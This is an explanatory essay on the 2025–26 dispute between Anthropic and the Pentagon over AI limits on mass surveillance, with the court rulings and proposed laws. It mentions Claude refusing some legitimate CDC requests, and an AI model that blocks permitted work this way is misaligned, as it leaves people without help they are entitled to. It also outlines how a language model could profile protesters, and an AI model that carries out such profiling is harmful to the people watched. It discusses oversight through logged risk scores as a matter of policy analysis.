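A language model can read, link and summarise the data an agency already holds or can buy. Data brokers sell personal information, much of it collected by phone apps, to customers that include American agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data covering people in the United States. Its staff had received permission to search the data on people in the country five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in a letter published in January 2024 that it bought records of internet connections, including some between people inside the country.

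In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency interpreted the ruling as not applying to data anyone could buy, and the Court has not decided that question.

Suppose a military intelligence office wants to know who is behind a series of demonstrations outside its bases. It could proceed as follows:

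1. Buy location data in which each phone has an advertising number but no name.
2. Pick out the phones that were at the demonstrations.
3. See where each phone spends the night, and match the address to public records.
4. Collect each person's public social media posts.
5. Have a language model read each file and summarise the person's views, friends and plans.

The office may never need a warrant, because nobody taps a phone or enters a home, but the project as a whole could still be illegal. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their right to free speech. But it has an exception for authorised law enforcement. Officials could try to invoke that exception if they treated the protests as a lead to organised violence, as Trump's 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism encourages them to do.

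Until recently, the amount of work involved discouraged such projects. If there were 10,000 demonstrators and an analyst needed two hours for each file, the job would take

10,000 × 2 ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 10 years of one analyst's time

If 100 copies of a model worked at once and each needed five minutes per file, they would finish in

10,000 × 5 ÷ 100 = 500 minutes

or a little over eight hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a contract that bans "mass surveillance" has to say what the phrase means. If it means only surveillance that is already illegal, the ban adds almost nothing to the law. If it means collecting information about many people, it covers the census. A more useful definition is compiling profiles of many people without grounds to suspect each of them. That would include the demonstrators but not a search for one suspected spy.

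Some cases would still be hard to classify. An agency looking for a bomber in a crowd of 10,000 might reasonably check every phone that was there. Whether that amounts to mass surveillance arguably depends on what the agency does with the other 9,999 records afterwards.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of the dispute is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, versions made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans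 and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with both limits in place.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract the department uses to buy AI services.

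Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government computer systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

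On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

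Purchased data seems to have been one of the last points in dispute. In a memo to employees that The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. This is one side's account, from an angry memo whose tone Amodei later apologised for. But it fits the company's public argument, which relied heavily on the government's power to buy such data without a warrant.

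### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes, and said the deal ruled out using it to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or automatically make high-stakes decisions about people.

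OpenAI published only extracts from its contract. The first extracts tied the surveillance limit to existing laws and Pentagon directives, so the limit may have prohibited little beyond what the law already did, as critics soon pointed out. In early March the company announced additional wording under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. It also said that the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its models.

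On paper, the new wording covers the purchased data that worried Anthropic. But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap, because an agency could say it was looking for foreigners and picked up Americans by accident. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have security-cleared employees involved. Amodei, a rival, dismissed the safety software as "safety theater" in his memo. Nobody outside can test that claim without seeing the contract and how the system works.

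### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. On this view, a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but it should not supply a system that the armed forces come to depend on and then forbid some lawful uses of it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, calls such a restriction a "private veto over lawful operations". The argument does not depend on trusting this administration. If Anthropic's executives can limit surveillance, executives with different politics could set limits that most Americans would dislike, and voters could not remove those executives.

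The Pentagon also says it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it describes as already illegal. It worries that a supplier's restrictions could disrupt an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

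Anthropic answers that the law was written before AI made this kind of analysis easy. It told the Pentagon in emails that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

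The Pentagon's case is weakest on enforcement. If the only limit is what the law allows, that limit depends on how the government interprets the law. In intelligence work, government lawyers often do this in secret, where the people affected cannot challenge their interpretation. Anthropic's position has weaknesses too. A company can change its terms whenever its interests or leaders change, and these terms protected only Americans.

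Many civil liberties advocates think that neither a contract nor a company policy can replace a statute. EFF has argued that people's privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people. The ACLU and CDT still supported Anthropic in court (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). A statute binds every supplier and agency it names, and a court can enforce it after the executives and officials who negotiated a contract have left. The best reason for having a contract is that it can take effect while Congress is still debating.

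### The rulings in California

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic could challenge the designation under one of them only in the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, so it sued both there and in California on the same day.

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the California measures on 26 March. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Her order left the department free to do so. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

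On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. She held that Congress had meant covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures would not work. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment himself, although department rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

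Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump had called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had operated under the two limits for two years without raising any supply chain concern. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.

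Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic was the easiest for the court to reject, because the government conceded that no statute supported it. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had taken no final action.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or deny its use. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict. The court upheld the designation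 by two votes to one on 25 September.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. In one known case, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. Katsas reasoned that these refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would work when needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

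Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny reports, she argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate subversion and deceit. On her reading, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words indicated which threats Congress had in mind.

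Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage. But the majority's reading has some support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law says "an adversary".

| | California judgment | D.C. Circuit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
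| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government acted over a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

The different statutes explain much of the split but not the disagreement over free speech. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. Both courts considered largely the same events and accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech. Lin thought the public criticism had led to the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the refusal to sign was enough to explain the exclusion. The measures before Lin were also much broader, and it is easier to believe that the Pentagon dropped a supplier over a contract term than that it needed to stop a contractor from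 using Claude in unrelated work.

Neither court decided whether the surveillance that Anthropic feared would be lawful, or whether a supplier's limits on it are a good idea.

### What has happened since

The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Lin's judgment blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, so civilian agencies may still use Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael has said publicly that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

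On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the request is supported by Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, though, and full courts grant few such requests.

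The dispute's effect on other suppliers may matter more than who wins it. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon now knows that openly refusing a use can get it excluded as a security risk. The technology trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as such a risk. Some suppliers will probably stop asking for limits. Others may do what OpenAI did and accept the "all lawful uses" wording while negotiating limits within it.

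### What a supplier can check on a closed network

Even if the Pentagon had accepted the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic could hardly have enforced it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ends when it delivers the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. The limits in its terms are purely contractual. Microsoft, by contrast, could see how much data Unit 8200 was storing and which services it used, and could switch those services off.

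These facts undermined one of the Pentagon's original arguments, Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that claim in the California case and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it. Government lawyers said that models are too large and opaque to check like hardware. They have a point, because testers can try only a small fraction of the requests a model will receive, but this is equally true of every other supplier's models.

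Anthropic would therefore most likely have learned of a breach from a leak, a journalist or a contractor, as NSO and Paragon usually did. It could then have sued, ended the contract or withheld the next version. Withholding new versions is a supplier's strongest means of enforcing its terms, because an AI model goes out of date quickly. But the D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon's need for new versions as a reason to worry about Anthropic, writing that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

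A model will tend to refuse whatever its developer trained it to refuse, even on a closed network. Anthropic trains Claude to respect values that include privacy and political freedom, so Claude might decline to list the organisers of a peaceful protest. This is a weak protection against a determined agency. The model handles one request at a time, and a request to summarise one person's file looks much the same whether the agency has one file or 10,000. The agency could also switch to a model that anyone can download, whose developer has no control over its use. Refusals also sometimes block legitimate work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found.

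The most promising check is for an inspector general, the official who investigates a department from within, to examine the risk scores that Claude Gov already records for each request. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the system cannot block anything. An inspector could review them without showing a company any secrets. The scores alone might miss mass surveillance, since each request could look harmless, so the inspector would also need to know how many people an office had profiled, where their data came from and what grounds it had for suspecting each of them. Such a record would resemble the tamper-proof log that Ní Aoláin proposed for spyware. Using an inspector would also answer the Pentagon's objection to a private veto, because the inspector works for the government. However, inspectors general depend on political support, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January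 2025.

### What Congress could change

An inspector also needs a rule to enforce, and under the "all lawful uses" term the only rules are those Congress has made. Two bills would change those rules in different ways.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data, such as location records, that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. That is true, but a foreign government cannot arrest an American protester at home. The bill would have made the first step in the example above much harder, but it would not have limited what an agency did with records it already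 held.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. The bill would write limits much like Anthropic's into law by barring the Pentagon from using any company's AI for domestic mass surveillance or to kill without human authorisation. But it covers only the Pentagon, and the agencies most likely to investigate protesters, such as the FBI and ICE, belong to other departments.

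To deal with the whole problem, a law would have to cover both buying and analyzing data, in every agency that can investigate Americans. It would also need a working definition of mass surveillance, which Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on. Requiring an agency to have specific grounds before it profiles a person would be a reasonable start. Courts already apply similar tests to searches, and the rule would apply whatever software the agency used.
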